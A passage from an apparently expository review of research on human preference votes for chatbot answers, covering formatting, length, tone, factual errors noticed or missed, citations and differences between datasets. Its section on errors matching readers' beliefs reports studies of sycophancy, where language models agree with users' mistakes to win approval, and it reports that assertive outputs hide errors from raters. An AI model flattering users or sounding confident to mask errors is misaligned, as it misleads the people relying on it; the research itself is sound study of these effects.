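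Other explanations are possible. Visitors decide whether to continue, and those who ask follow-up questions may have harder problems or may read more carefully from the start. The way bold was counted may matter too. The researchers added up the bold passages in all the replies before the vote, so ten extra passages could be in one reply or spread over four, where they would be less noticeable. But they added up length the same way, and its weight fell much less, so the counting probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

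An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by removing bold from randomly chosen replies. If the signal explanation is right, removing bold should change more of the votes cast after one question than of those cast after several.

### What formatting does in different tasks

The weight of formatting varies with what people ask for. An asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

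| Task | Bold | Code blocks | Lists | Emoji | Headings | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | +38.9%* | −1.5% | −1.6% | −0.2% | −0.7% | 2,618 |
| Summarisation | +34.7%* | −4.5% | +2.0% | +5.7% | +10.2% | 2,943 |
| Code | +28.1%* | +13.1%* | +2.5% | +0.6% | +6.3% | 9,749 |
| Explanation | +26.7%* | −1.0% | +14.4%* | +0.9% | +7.3%* | 44,870 |
| Ideas | +19.1%* | +6.4% | +3.2% | −2.1% | +13.3%* | 4,408 |
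| Maths | +16.3% | +10.3% | +4.7% | +7.2% | +1.5% | 1,472 |
| Writing | +15.1%* | −6.1%* | +3.8% | +11.5%* | +9.6%* | 12,587 |
| List or table | +7.8% | +16.8%* | −3.3% | +13.1%* | +16.9%* | 2,956 |
| Translation | −11.8% | +23.2%* | +12.1% | +5.5% | +3.0% | 2,451 |

Of the 45 estimates, 17 have an asterisk, whereas chance alone would produce about two. But the keyword rules left about a third of the prompts unclassified, and these regressions don't include length or language, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single estimate.

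Bold has its largest weights in advice and summarisation, where readers may want to find the main points quickly. Its only negative estimate is for translation, where emphasis has no obvious purpose, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Code blocks did well in translation, perhaps because they separate the translation from the rest of the response and make it easy to copy.

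Bold text also had a positive weight in all 14 subject areas tested separately, from 15.0% in education to 63.7% in politics and government. The result could be due to chance in three of the smaller subjects.

### Tone and emoji on Chatbot Arena

The Compar:IA study counts emoji but doesn't measure tone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added both emoji and tone to style control on Chatbot Arena in April 2025. (These are not the Chen and colleagues who analysed PRISM.) Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted each model's replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. It was instructed to ignore the subject and judge only the manner, so a cheerful answer about a funeral would count as positive. Tone here means friendliness, not how confidently an answer states its claims.

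Judged by simple win rates, friendliness seems to matter a great deal. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 63.7% of the time and negative ones 78.3%, while positive answers beat neutral ones 58.6%. Very negative answers, which can be angry or sarcastic, also did surprisingly well, beating neutral ones 54.0% of the time and mildly negative ones 64.8%. Chen and colleagues think this is because some users ask to be insulted ("Roast me") and prefer a model that plays along.

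Tone matters much less in the regression. A very positive tone had a weight of 0.0285, about the same as headings and about an eighth of the weight of length. Neutral and negative tones had weights of −0.0258 and −0.0428. Unlike the regression, the win rates don't account for which model wrote each answer, so they would be too high if the strongest models of early 2025 were also the most cheerful. Cheerful answers also tend to be longer or more heavily formatted: when the researchers left length and formatting out of the regression, the weight of a very positive tone rose from 0.0285 to 0.0419.

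Emoji hardly mattered, with a weight of −0.0039. In Compar:IA, emoji raised the odds by 3.3%, but the French regression doesn't include tone, so that effect may reflect the friendliness of the answers that contained emoji. Different voters or different uses of emoji could also explain such a small gap.

Adjusting for tone and style lowered the ranks of two expressive models, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued tone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that friendlier answers may also be better. For example, a refusal could easily count as dismissive but lose because it didn't help.

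### Length, formatting and loading time on SEAL Showdown

Visitors to Compar:IA and Chatbot Arena come to compare models, but the votes described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) come from people who were already using a chat application for their own purposes. The application occasionally offers them a second reply from another model next to their current model's, and prompts them to choose the one they prefer.

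An answer that was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Assuming that the side of the screen an answer is on has no effect, the remaining 13% were ties, and the longer answer won 77% of the votes that weren't ties. These figures don't account for which models wrote the answers, and 2,000 tokens is almost three times the length of a typical Compar:IA answer.

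In Scale AI's regression, users preferred answers that were longer, had more formatting elements and took more time to load. The report gives the directions of these effects but not their weights. The researchers suspect that users assume a slow answer has been carefully considered.

Scale AI's later results give little support to the idea that users trust slow answers. Its November 2025 *SEAL Showdown* post on GPT-5 compared versions of the model that reasoned for different amounts of time before answering. Without any adjustment for style, the versions with low, medium and high reasoning effort ranked 18th, 18th and 20th, so more reasoning did not improve the ranking. This isn't a clean test, however, because extra reasoning also changes what an answer contains.

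Technical settings can affect how a model's answers are presented, and therefore its ranking. Scale AI used the text exactly as OpenAI's API returned it, and OpenAI's o3 often returned unformatted text. Adjusting for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth place to fifth. Adjusting for length alone lowered two wordier models, Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. By November, with more models on the list, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first without style control and twelfth with it.

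On all three sites, longer answers and answers with more formatting tend to win more often, even after accounting for each model's general strength. This is some evidence that the pattern holds across different kinds of users: French-speaking visitors to a state website, volunteers on an international one, and people using a chatbot for everyday tasks. Controlling for style also substantially changes the rankings of well-known models on all three sites.

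The Chatbot Arena and Compar:IA analyses seem to disagree about whether length or formatting matters more. On Chatbot Arena, length far outweighs every kind of formatting, while in the full Compar:IA regression, bold outweighs length. Most of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of measures, since length also came first on Compar:IA before the researchers added language to the regression. Scale AI's report doesn't settle the question because it doesn't include its weights.

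### Bias or part of a good answer?

On Compar:IA's live leaderboard on 27 July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Calling this a correction assumes that GPT-5.3 is the better model.

If formatting only misleads voters, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to the results of benchmarks that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by comparing three versions of the ranking with seven such benchmarks. The last three columns of the table give each version's correlation with each benchmark.

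| Benchmark | What it tests | Models | No adjustment | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | Mixed tasks | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | Research-level mathematics | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
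| SciCode | Scientific programming | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting the rankings for formatting lowered their correlation with all seven benchmarks. None of the drops is statistically reliable, and together they are weaker evidence than they seem because the benchmarks cover many of the same models. For the Epoch index, which has the most models, the true change could lie anywhere between −0.079 and +0.054. The test therefore doesn't support the idea that adjusted rankings measure capability better, but it doesn't rule out a modest improvement.

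The comparison also leaves out the most interesting cases, GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium. Neither has an exact match in the Epoch index, so we can't use it to check whether their large moves were justified. Even perfect agreement with FrontierMath, a math benchmark, wouldn't show which model is better at other tasks, such as giving cooking advice.

Large changes in rank can also exaggerate the effect of an adjustment, because many models have nearly equal ratings and a small change in rating can move a model past twenty others. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from third to 24th, but reversed the predicted winner in only 5.3% of the votes.

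Voters may favour bold type regardless of what an answer says, in which case style control removes a bias. Alternatively, better models may organise their answers more clearly, and style control then underrates them. Models that used more formatting had higher ratings (a correlation of 0.60), but because the ratings come from the same votes, either explanation would produce this correlation.

Research on teaching materials gives some support to the second explanation. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they had read. If bold type makes an answer easier to use, voters can reasonably prefer it. The results by task also fit this explanation. Voters favoured code blocks in answers about code but not in prose, whereas a general liking for formatting should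 appear in every task.

o3 is better evidence that formatting can win votes without reflecting ability. Returning plain text did not make the model less capable, but voters still seem to have penalized it. That penalty is unfair if the ranking is meant to measure ability, but reasonable if it is meant to measure which answers people would rather read. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

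## Factual accuracy: noticing errors and weighing them

A factual error affects an annotator's vote only if she notices it, and the effect then depends on how much she counts it against the answer. Errors are harder to notice than formatting such as bold type, because a false statement looks just like a true one. An annotator who doesn't know the boiling point of water on Everest, for example, has to look it up before she can choose between 70 °C and 85 °C. We can't tell from a vote alone whether she missed an error or noticed it and gave it little weight.

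Suppose 1,000 annotators each compare a different pair of answers. The two answers in each pair are equally good, except that one contains a factual error. The table shows how two invented groups of annotators might vote.

| Annotators | Pairs in which they notice the error | Votes for the accurate answer in those pairs | Votes for it in the other pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless but strict | 200 | 190 | 400 of 800 | 590 |
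| Careful but lenient | 1,000 | 590 | – | 590 |

When the careless group notices an error, it prefers the accurate answer by odds of 19 to 1, but it notices no error in 800 of the 1,000 pairs and chooses at random in those. The careful group notices every error but gives errors little weight. In both groups the accurate answer wins by 590 votes to 410, or odds of 1.44 to 1, so a regression on either group's votes would give accuracy the same modest weight.

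If annotators notice a share $d$ of the errors, then choose the accurate answer with probability $q$, and choose at random when they notice nothing, the accurate answer wins with probability

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + d\,\big(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Researchers could separate $d$ from $q$ by pointing out the error before the vote, which makes $d$ equal to 1. The accurate answer's win rate would rise to 95% in the careless group and stay at 59% in the careful one. Even without that test, $d$ must be at least $2P - 1$ because $q$ can't exceed 1, so a win rate of 59% means that annotators noticed at least 18% of the errors.

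People who miss an error may favor the false answer rather than choose at random, because invented details can make it look more informative. Suppose the careless group noticed only 100 errors and rejected the false answer in 95 of those cases. If the false answer won 55% of the other 900 votes, the accurate answer would get 95 + 405 = 500 votes. Accuracy would then seem to have no weight, even though this group rejects nearly every error it notices.

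### Ten kinds of error and one overall score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had two groups of crowdworkers judge the same 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by four models of the time and by human writers. One group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The other group checked each output for ten kinds of error, marking whether it was harmful, was ungrammatical, claimed to do things a chatbot can't do, repeated itself, refused a reasonable request, ignored formatting instructions, strayed off topic, was factually wrong, misrepresented the request, or contradicted itself. Crowdworkers saw two outputs side by side but scored each separately, so the results are ratings rather than choices between outputs.

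The researchers then used Lasso regression to predict the overall scores from the errors. Each error has a weight, which is the number of points an output loses when it has that error. Lasso shrinks every weight towards zero and removes the smallest ones. Refusal lowered scores the most. Factual errors lowered them much less, as did misrepresenting the request, which is a failure of factual consistency. Four of the ten errors had zero weight.

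Those four were also the rarest, and Lasso shrinks the weights of rare errors more. In its usual form, it reduces the weight of an error that occurs in a share $p$ of the outputs by roughly $\alpha / (p(1-p))$ points. Hosking and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01. The crowdworkers marked factual errors in about 6% of outputs, so the weight of those errors falls by about 0.18 points. The reduction is around half a point for refusals, at about 2%, and a whole point for an error in 1% of outputs. Harmful outputs could therefore have scored almost a point lower than the rest without the regression showing it. The shrinkage can't explain why refusal outweighed factual errors, though, because it reduced the weight of refusal more.

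A better explanation is that refusals are much easier to notice. A reader recognises a refusal in the first sentence, but may have to look something up to find a factual error. The people marking errors agreed with each other more about refusals (0.94 on a coefficient similar to kappa) than about factual errors (0.64). The people giving overall scores weren't told to check anything, so many of them probably never noticed the errors whose weight the regression was estimating.

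Even people who look for errors can confuse them with low overall quality. As a check on attention, Hosking and colleagues mixed in outputs that the same model had written for a different prompt. These outputs didn't answer the request, but they were no less likely to be true, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request. Crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in them. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of the whole text and then find faults to match it.

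### Errors in a confident tone

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of 1,500 outputs. Hidden instructions told the models to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the three researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. These are the shares of outputs in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

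| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowd rate as a share of researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, while the researchers found about twice as many errors in these as in the cautious outputs. The pattern was similar for factual consistency. Crowdworkers marked 2.6% of assertive outputs and 8.5% of cautious ones as misrepresenting the request, while the researchers marked 19.3% and 14.6%. Complex language made no clear difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers found.

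The last column of the table only approximates the share of errors that the crowd caught, since crowdworkers may also have marked true statements as false. The researchers' sample contains only about 60 outputs per instruction, so the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three outputs. They also concede that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. But the main result doesn't depend on small differences. With no instruction about tone, crowdworkers told to look for factual errors, and to use Wikipedia or Google, reported them about a fifth as often as the researchers did.

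The annotators probably didn't search for long. They were paid 60 pence per pair, and the typical hourly rate across the experiments was just over £13, which suggests they spent less than three minutes checking each pair of outputs for a list of possible errors.

Assertive outputs also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality. The instructions changed more than the tone, so readers may not have liked confidence for its own sake. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model in cautious mode wrote that it didn't know much about the subject and described ordinary gin, while in assertive mode it gave a recipe. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and cautious outputs tended to be shorter, which left fewer statements that could be wrong.

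### Planted errors

Wu and Aji planted errors in the answers themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve versions, which differed in length and in the mistakes they contained, and corrected the results by hand. Minor errors were mostly made-up names or wrong numbers, while major errors were false claims and bad advice. For a question about coping with stress, the version with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

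A crowd of 377 people compared the answers in all 5,280 possible pairings, counting both orders. Twenty experts judged 200 of those pairings. They were experts in English, not in the subjects of the questions, and each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The scores use the chess-style scale and start at 1,000.

| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
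| Correct, about 100 words | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| One minor factual error | 1,074 | 1,137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1,032 | 1,024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1,025 | 892 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1,041 | 1,138 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1,015 | 1,108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1,029 |

If a tie counts as half a win, the crowd's scores imply that a correct answer beats one with several major errors 59% of the time, and the experts' scores imply 83%. If people who miss the errors choose at random, the crowd must have noticed errors in at least 19% of these flawed answers and the experts in at least 65%.

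The study's main finding, that factual errors lower an answer's rating less than bad grammar or brevity, applies to answers with several major errors only in the crowd's ratings, and there the difference from bad grammar is tiny. Based on the crowd's scores, such an answer would beat a short, correct one 58% of the time and an ungrammatical one 51% of the time. Based on the experts' scores, the short answer would beat it 69% of the time and the ungrammatical one 78% of the time. Both groups rated an answer with just one minor error above the short and ungrammatical ones. The experts penalized several minor errors about as much as halving the length.

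With 200 comparisons, each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' judgments, so gaps of 20 or 30 points mean little. The larger gaps may be smaller than the real differences, because the scores start out equal and move a little after each comparison, and 33 comparisons are too few for them to spread out fully.

The crowd's main problem seems to have been failing to notice errors. Wu and Aji also asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, the crowd gave short, correct answers almost the same score (963) as short answers with several major errors (955). Annotators didn't have to weigh accuracy against length or style on that question, so those who had seen the errors should have easily told the two kinds of answer apart. Asking about accuracy separately can't help annotators who haven't read closely enough to judge it. The website required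 them to spend at least 20 seconds on each pair, but two 100-word answers take about 50 seconds to read at an ordinary pace.

### Errors that match the reader's beliefs

Careful reading doesn't reveal an error that the reader also believes. She has no reason to check the claim, and may even trust the answer more because it agrees with her.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of this in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworker dataset. (Sycophancy is seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a mistake.) GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. The researchers then estimated each feature's weight with a regression like the ones described earlier, but without model strengths. They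 assumed in advance that most weights were close to zero, which guards against reading too much into chance patterns.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which reply was chosen, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also raised a reply's chances. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. A regression using all the features correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, nearly as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

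The crowdworkers who chose between these replies had also written the prompts, so "the user's beliefs" were often their own. But a reply can match a belief because the belief is correct. Sharma and colleagues controlled for truthfulness in their regression using GPT-4's judgments. Where GPT-4 failed to recognise that the user was right, the regression would have attributed some of the preference for a true answer to agreement with the user.

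*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tests HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. People may therefore reward flattery in some kinds of conversation but not in general.

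Sharma and colleagues also compared replies that corrected a user's mistaken belief with well-written replies that confirmed it. People tended to prefer the truthful reply, but not reliably. Good writing makes the error harder to notice here, because a persuasive defence of it gives the reader reasons to keep believing it.

### Citations as a substitute for checking

Readers who don't check a claim may still look for a sign that it could be checked, such as the link or number that chatbots that search the web usually put after each claim.

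*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes between March and May 2025 on pairs of answers from chatbots that search the web. Voters asked their own questions in a separate tab on the Chatbot Arena site. The researchers added properties of the citations to a Bradley–Terry regression, as in style control. The number of citations had a weight of 0.209, meaning that a typical difference in the number of citations was associated with 23% higher odds of winning. Length had a larger weight, 0.334.

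For about 800 conversations, the researchers also tested whether the citations supported the text. A language model split each answer into claims, read the web page cited for each one, and decided whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285, and irrelevant ones 0.273. Between otherwise evenly matched answers, those weights give win rates of 57.1% and 56.8%, a difference far too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size.

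Voters seem to have counted the citations without opening them, but other explanations would produce similar weights. An irrelevant citation doesn't make a claim false, and an answer with many citations may simply contain more information. One search model beat its opponents 63.9% of the time when it retrieved a lot of web material and 57.6% when it retrieved a medium amount, and models that retrieve more also cite more. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational. An experiment could settle this by replacing the links in an otherwise unchanged answer with irrelevant ones.

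With the number of citations held constant, answers that linked to technology sites, community blogs and social media were more likely to win votes, while answers that linked to Wikipedia were more likely to lose (a weight of −0.071). The researchers read some of the rejected answers and found two possible reasons. Wikipedia articles can be too long and broad for the question, and they can be out of date. In one case, the losing answer to a question about sports news cited Wikipedia, and the winner cited the sports section of a news site. The voter could have reacted to the name of the site or to outdated information in the answer.

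Researchers judging scientific answers gave different results. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, which records the choices of 102 researchers, and 169 from ResearchQA, which had 31 annotators at PhD level. Both groups could consult the cited sources. The analysis separates the number of citations from their diversity, which it measures as

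$$C_D = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. Four citations to four different papers give a diversity of 2. If three of the four go to the same paper, it falls to 0.81.

The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation increase in each factor changed an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Factor | SciArena | ResearchQA |
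|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatches between text and reference list | – | −10.1 |
| Greater length | −1.2 (could be chance) | +21.4 |

The negative effect of more citations was estimated with source diversity held constant, unlike the Search Arena result, which seems to contradict it. When diversity is constant, extra citations are largely repeats, such as citing four papers twice each instead of once, and a reader may well find those distracting. On Search Arena, answers with more citations generally cited more sources, so the weight on citation count also includes the appeal of diversity. The voters and questions differed too, so this is probably only part of the explanation.

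ResearchQA's annotators clearly penalised mismatches, where a citation number in the text had no entry in the reference list or an entry was never cited in the text. Readers can spot these by comparing the text with the list, without opening any of the papers. The study didn't measure whether the papers support the claims, so it doesn't show that these annotators would have penalised an irrelevant citation. Hou and colleagues warn that even experts can judge citations by rule of thumb, and suggest clear criteria for citations and tools that display the relevant passage of each source.

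### When readers can check

If accuracy has a low weight mainly because annotators miss errors, its weight should rise when checking is easier. The summary labellers had a short source text at hand, and summaries with many hallucinated facts lost heavily. In a few studies of chatbot answers, annotators also had more help than usual.

Asking people to look for errors can change their overall verdict. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the people who marked errors also gave each output an overall score. For almost every kind of error, these scores were more closely related to the errors than were the scores from people who hadn't seen the list of error types. The list may have helped them notice errors, or led them to think errors should count. Wu and Aji's crowd workers didn't judge accuracy any better when asked about it separately, so the effect probably depends on whether people actually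 check when prompted.

Annotators in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) saw the relevant source text next to two conversations about the same question. They called 39 of the 96 pairs equally good. In 41 of the other 57 (72%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 82%), they chose the answer that a model judge had scored as more correct. If ties count as half a win, the higher-scored answer won 63% of the time. The test had no group without the source text, so it can't show how much the text helped.

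Knowing the subject should also help annotators judge accuracy, especially when they wrote the question. In one part of *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), annotators give an overall preference on randomly assigned questions. In another, experts judge answers to their own questions, one criterion at a time. The reasoning is that these experts already understand what a good answer requires, so they should rely less on surface features.

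Programmers can go further and run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked 12 programmers to judge 56 pairs of answers to programming questions. Each pair had one answer from the free version of ChatGPT and one from a person on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, so the pairs don't compare two models. The ChatGPT of 2023 was also much less accurate than current models. When the researchers checked 517 of its answers, they found incorrect information in 52% of them.

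All 12 participants tested code from at least one answer, and seven mentioned searching the web or reading documentation, yet they failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers. This study directly measured whether people notice errors, which most preference studies don't do. The programmers caught about three errors in five, far more than the one in five suggested by the results from Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, though the tasks were too different for a strict comparison.

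Accuracy also seems to have mattered a good deal in the programmers' choices. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated human answers more correct on average (4.41 out of 5, against 3.21 for ChatGPT). Ten of the 12 programmers named correctness as the main reason for their preferences. Human answers also scored higher for conciseness and usefulness, so the preference can't be attributed to correctness alone.

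When participants preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was incorrect 77% of the time. That figure depends partly on how many of the ChatGPT answers in the study were wrong, so it doesn't show that errors had no effect on preferences. But seven participants said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations had made them believe a wrong answer, which is consistent with missed errors. Kabir and colleagues found that people missed errors most often when checking meant running code in a full programming environment or reading long documentation.

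Six of the 12 participants blamed their mistakes on not knowing enough about the topic, but the researchers found no significant link between expertise and missing errors. With so few participants, the study could have detected only a strong link.

None of these studies varied only the time people had to check, so we can only guess how much extra time would help. Kabir and colleagues' participants mostly wanted checking to be easier. They suggested links to official documentation and a way to run the code inside the answer, which would help programmers notice more errors even if they didn't care more about accuracy.

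## How the weights differ between tasks, communities and people

Each weight reported so far is an average over the votes in one dataset, and preferences sometimes differ between datasets. Replies that refuse a request tend to lose on Chatbot Arena, while replies that comply with a violent or illegal request tend to lose in HH-RLHF.

Movva and colleagues describe how a preference dataset arises as a product of three probabilities:

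$$P(x)\;\times\;P(r_A, r_B \mid x)\;\times\;P(y \mid x, r_A, r_B)$$

Someone writes a prompt $x$, models produce two replies $r_A$ and $r_B$, and an annotator makes a choice $y$. A weight can change if the prompts, the replies or the annotators change. Suppose annotators prefer replies with jokes in one dataset and replies without them in another. The first dataset may contain more light-hearted questions, its jokes may be funnier, or its annotators may like jokes more.

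### Finding features without a list

The regressions in earlier sections could only weigh factors that someone had thought to measure. *What's In My Human Feedback?* finds the factors in the data. It first uses an OpenAI model to convert each reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Subtracting reply B's list from reply A's represents how the two replies differ, but people can't tell what the resulting numbers mean.

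A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, compresses this difference $e$ into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{in}}\,e) \qquad\qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{out}}\,z$$

The first step computes 32 numbers, called features, keeps the largest (about four per pair) and sets the rest to zero. The second step rebuilds the 1,536 numbers from the features that remain. Training adjusts $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ to bring $\hat{e}$ as close to $e$ as possible. Because so few features are kept for each pair, the network reconstructs $e$ most closely if each feature represents a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as one reply refusing and the other answering. A feature's value is positive when reply A has more of it and negative when reply B does.

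To name each feature, the researchers gave GPT-5 five pairs with high values for it and asked what distinguished the replies. GPT-5 mini then read 300 other pairs and judged which reply fitted the description better. The researchers kept a feature only if these judgments correlated reliably with its values. In a test on seven datasets, about 20 of the 32 features passed, compared with about five when Movva and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, an older way of compressing data.

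Nothing up to this point uses the votes. The named features show what a dataset can measure, and a developer could check them before paying anyone to vote. To find out what annotators preferred, the researchers ran a regression for each feature $j$:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the difference in word count and $\beta_j$ is the feature's weight. The formula has no term for model strength and tests one feature at a time, so a weight may partly reflect better models or other features that occur alongside it. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. Their results therefore don't show how much accuracy matters.

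The features explain some datasets far better than others. On Chatbot Arena, they achieved 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, but on HH-RLHF only 30%, so the list omits most of what predicts the HH-RLHF choices. The features also overlap with the reasons people gave. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of written explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random ones. This overlap is limited evidence of why people chose as they did, because when Wu swapped the replies, people readily explained choices they had never made.

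### What each community rewards

The table shows some of the larger effects and some that are relevant to differences between communities. As before, each figure is a difference in win rate at equal length. If two replies are otherwise evenly matched, a difference of −31 points means that the one that refuses wins about 34.5% of the time and the other wins 65.5%.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Difference in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
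|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Informative answer, not a refusal or brief acknowledgment | +44 | 23% |
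| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 | 18% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

PRISM's annotators, who often discussed contentious subjects, preferred replies that engaged with the topic while keeping some balance. Win rates were 14 points lower for replies that declined to express an opinion on a controversial topic and 8 points lower for replies that asserted definite opinions.

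Each dataset has its own features, so Movva and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini check 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for one common set. Preferences on Reddit and Chatbot Arena were often the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. Flippant jokes made a reply more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena users strongly favoured an informal tone, whereas the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of it. Reddit users liked replies that were critical and stressed negative consequences, but Community Alignment's annotators disliked them.

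This difference between Reddit users and paid annotators may not be one of taste, because the two groups judged different text in different situations. People wrote the Reddit comments, and their jokes may well be better than those of a 2022 chatbot. Many Reddit voters also didn't ask the question, so they lose nothing when a joke doesn't answer it, while a crowdworker talking with a model may have wanted the answer.

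Instructions explain part of the contrast over refusals. When HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were instructed to pick the more harmful reply, the dataset counts their pick as the loser. Chatbot Arena's voters had no such instruction and had written the requests themselves. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model typically refused a toxic request, such as one for a sexual story, while the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the latter. Replies that avoided sexual content also lost 14 points, and this barely changed when the researchers dropped every pair containing an explicit refusal.

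### Reversing 1,000 votes

Because the method links each feature to particular pairs, a developer can change the votes behind an unwanted preference. Movva and colleagues trained one reward model on the original Chatbot Arena votes and others after swapping the winner and loser in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing gets 25% right, the model trained on the original votes got 8.9%. With 1,000 pairs swapped, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no detectable loss on other skills such as maths and following instructions.

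The two releases of Arena votes they used contain about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small share of the votes had a large effect on safety. The same reversals changed the ratings of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The reversed labels no longer record what voters preferred. Movva and colleagues call the original votes misaligned, but that is a judgment about what a model should do, which can't be derived from the votes. A developer who wants a safe assistant has good reason to reverse them, but someone studying what Arena users like needs the original votes.

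### Preferences that the replies don't allow

The replies that annotators choose between can produce a misleading weight, as with the strong dislike of sustainability in Community Alignment. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. For example, someone who wanted elegant outfits for a formal event got advice to rent or buy second-hand, and someone building a first website got a suggestion to choose a host that runs on renewable energy.

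The instruction to express diverse values probably made the model more likely to bring up values that nobody had asked about. The weight of −34 points therefore describes how people react to irrelevant mentions of sustainability. A reward model could wrongly apply that weight to questions where sustainability matters.

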